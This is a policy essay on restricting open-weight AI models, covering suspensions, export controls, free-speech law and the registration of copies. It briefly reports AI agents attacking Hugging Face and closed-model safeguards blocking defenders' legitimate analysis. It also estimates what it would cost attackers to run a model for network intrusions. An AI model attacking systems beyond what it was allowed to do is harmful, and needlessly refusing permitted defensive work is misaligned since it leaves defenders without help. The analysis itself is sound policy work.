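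Governments could also try to deny users the chips needed to run the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one because they are physical goods that officials can track. Cloud companies could refuse to run Model D for their customers, which would make it hard to offer the model to millions of people.

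A small group of attackers needs far less. They could shrink Model D to 200 gigabytes by compressing each parameter from two bytes to half a byte, then run it on three H100 chips for $144 a day, at $2 per chip-hour. AISI tested models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and estimated that one long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, another Z.ai model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten thousand attempts would cost between about $12,000 and $460,000, which a criminal gang could afford, though many attempts would fail, particularly against a network with people defending it.

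The remaining option is to strengthen the likely targets, which works no matter who has a copy of the model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research institute's work, describes an urgent weakness in how browser developers release security fixes. They publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study it to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Governments could pay for hospitals to install updates faster and replace machines that no longer receive them.

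### How much time a suspension gains

Suspending a closed model is most useful when no open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI and AISI, the two main sources of estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind, use different methods. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January to May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the older model's. AISI compared how well open and closed models performed on hacking tasks.

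| Estimate | Ability measured | Open models' lag | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Developers may tune open models to public benchmarks; unreleased closed models left out |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | Does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Up to 7 months | Few networks, with nobody defending them |
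| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Depends on one leading open model, GLM-5.3 |

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testing may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through other companies' services, which may make them perform worse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models in offensive hacking but could not complete the hardest stages of an attack.

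Suppose Developer A releases Model B on 1 January and open models lag four months behind, so that one with similar abilities would appear around 1 May. If officials suspended Model B on its first day, they would delay general access to those abilities by about four months. If they took 58 days, as the ordinary European procedure might, the delay would be only about two months. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order and the first final order could together last 135 days. That is longer than the lag, so an open model might match Model B before the Secretary had to make a second finding. If the lag is six to seven months, as the newer estimate for hacking suggests, a first-day suspension would delay general access to Model B's hacking abilities until at least July.

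The gain disappears if another company offers an equally capable hosted model. It could exceed the lag if open developers have been training on Model B's answers, because a suspension would cut off their supply. Officials could also lengthen the gain by delaying open releases. A three-month delay would extend it from four months to seven, but a single leading open developer publishing on time would cancel the extension.

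The four months gained by a suspension help only if somebody uses them to repair hospital software. The suspension wastes much of that time if it also takes Model B away from security teams, as the June order at first did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### What American law allows

Export-control law gives US officials little power over weights that a developer wants to publish. The regulations exclude "published" information, which Lawfare explains must be generally available to the public. A developer can meet that condition by posting its weights on a public website without restrictions. A company could therefore publish its weights without a licence even if it would need one to send them to a single foreign customer.

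The Commerce Department kept this exclusion in its first rule on weights. In January 2025 it proposed to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but not those of open models. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reason, that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The word "currently" left room to change the rule later. But on 13 May 2025 the department began to withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

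The department could narrow the exclusion, as it has done for guns. Its regulations control certain files for making firearms even after somebody posts them online, if the files are ready for a 3D printer or a similar machine. A comparable exception for the weights of very dangerous models would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program. An appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts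 have often cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

The government can sometimes ban the distribution of code even when the code is protected as speech. In 2001 the appeals court in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, sued after the State Department made it take down files for 3D-printing a pistol. In 2016 an appeals court left that restriction in place for the time being without deciding whether the files were protected.

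Under these cases, the government cannot dismiss a free-speech claim just because the speech is computer code. No court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein argues that they generally are not. He reasons that even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and learn what idea they express, so weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. He accepts that a restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, though most people use hosted models. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues instead that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

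Rozenshtein has the better argument about a narrow rule based on tested abilities. A ban on publishing all large models would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge because it would also stop much harmless research. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless. A legislature could borrow them from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to ban a film, to go to court themselves for a prompt ruling. For weights, that would mean a fixed delay before release that only a judge could extend.

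### Openness and restraint

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted models cannot fully match. Researchers can examine how a model works internally and repeat one another's experiments. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. No provider can alter or withdraw the model it relies on, which has mattered more to foreign customers since the shutdown of Fable 5. Open models are also cheaper. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, gave lower costs as one reason for lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

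Downloadable models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) uses the case to argue against a US ban on foreign open models. It also cites a source who told Axios that leading American laboratories or their allies lobby for such a ban every few months. Legislators should remember that a ban would benefit these companies by removing cheap competitors.

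The first argument for restricting releases is that officials can lift a mistaken suspension but cannot undo a mistaken release. Misuse is also already happening. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Bengio and colleagues find that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web, doubts that defenders can keep up, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

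Both sides have good evidence, but much of it is about different models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and was still good enough to help Hugging Face. This suggests defenders could manage if the most dangerous releases were delayed by a few months, provided closed developers gave them proper access in the meantime. It does not justify restricting the thousands of weaker models that researchers and small companies use. As with a suspension, officials should first check whether people can already get the same ability elsewhere, in this case by downloading a model such as GLM-5.3.

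### Registering and terminating every copy

The Oxford signatories' demand to register open-source copies and derivatives is workable if it applies to hosting sites and companies that sell access to a copy. Hosting sites could regularly send the authority a list of the declared derivatives of each registered model, and the companies could register themselves. Officials would then know where most people were using Model D and whom to warn. Registering everyone who downloads a model, including students who experiment with it, would overwhelm the authority and still miss people who wanted to hide.

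Governments cannot meet the signatories' other demand, to terminate every copy of a model that crosses a red line, once a developer has published the weights. If 10,000 people had Model D and 99.9% deleted it when asked, ten people would still have it, and any of them could post it again. To do much better, officials would have to search private computers, which would be very intrusive and would still miss copies abroad. A legislature should therefore require developers and hosting sites to stop distributing the model, cloud companies to stop running it, and businesses to delete their copies. The duty to terminate every copy makes sense only for a model whose weights have never left the control of known companies.
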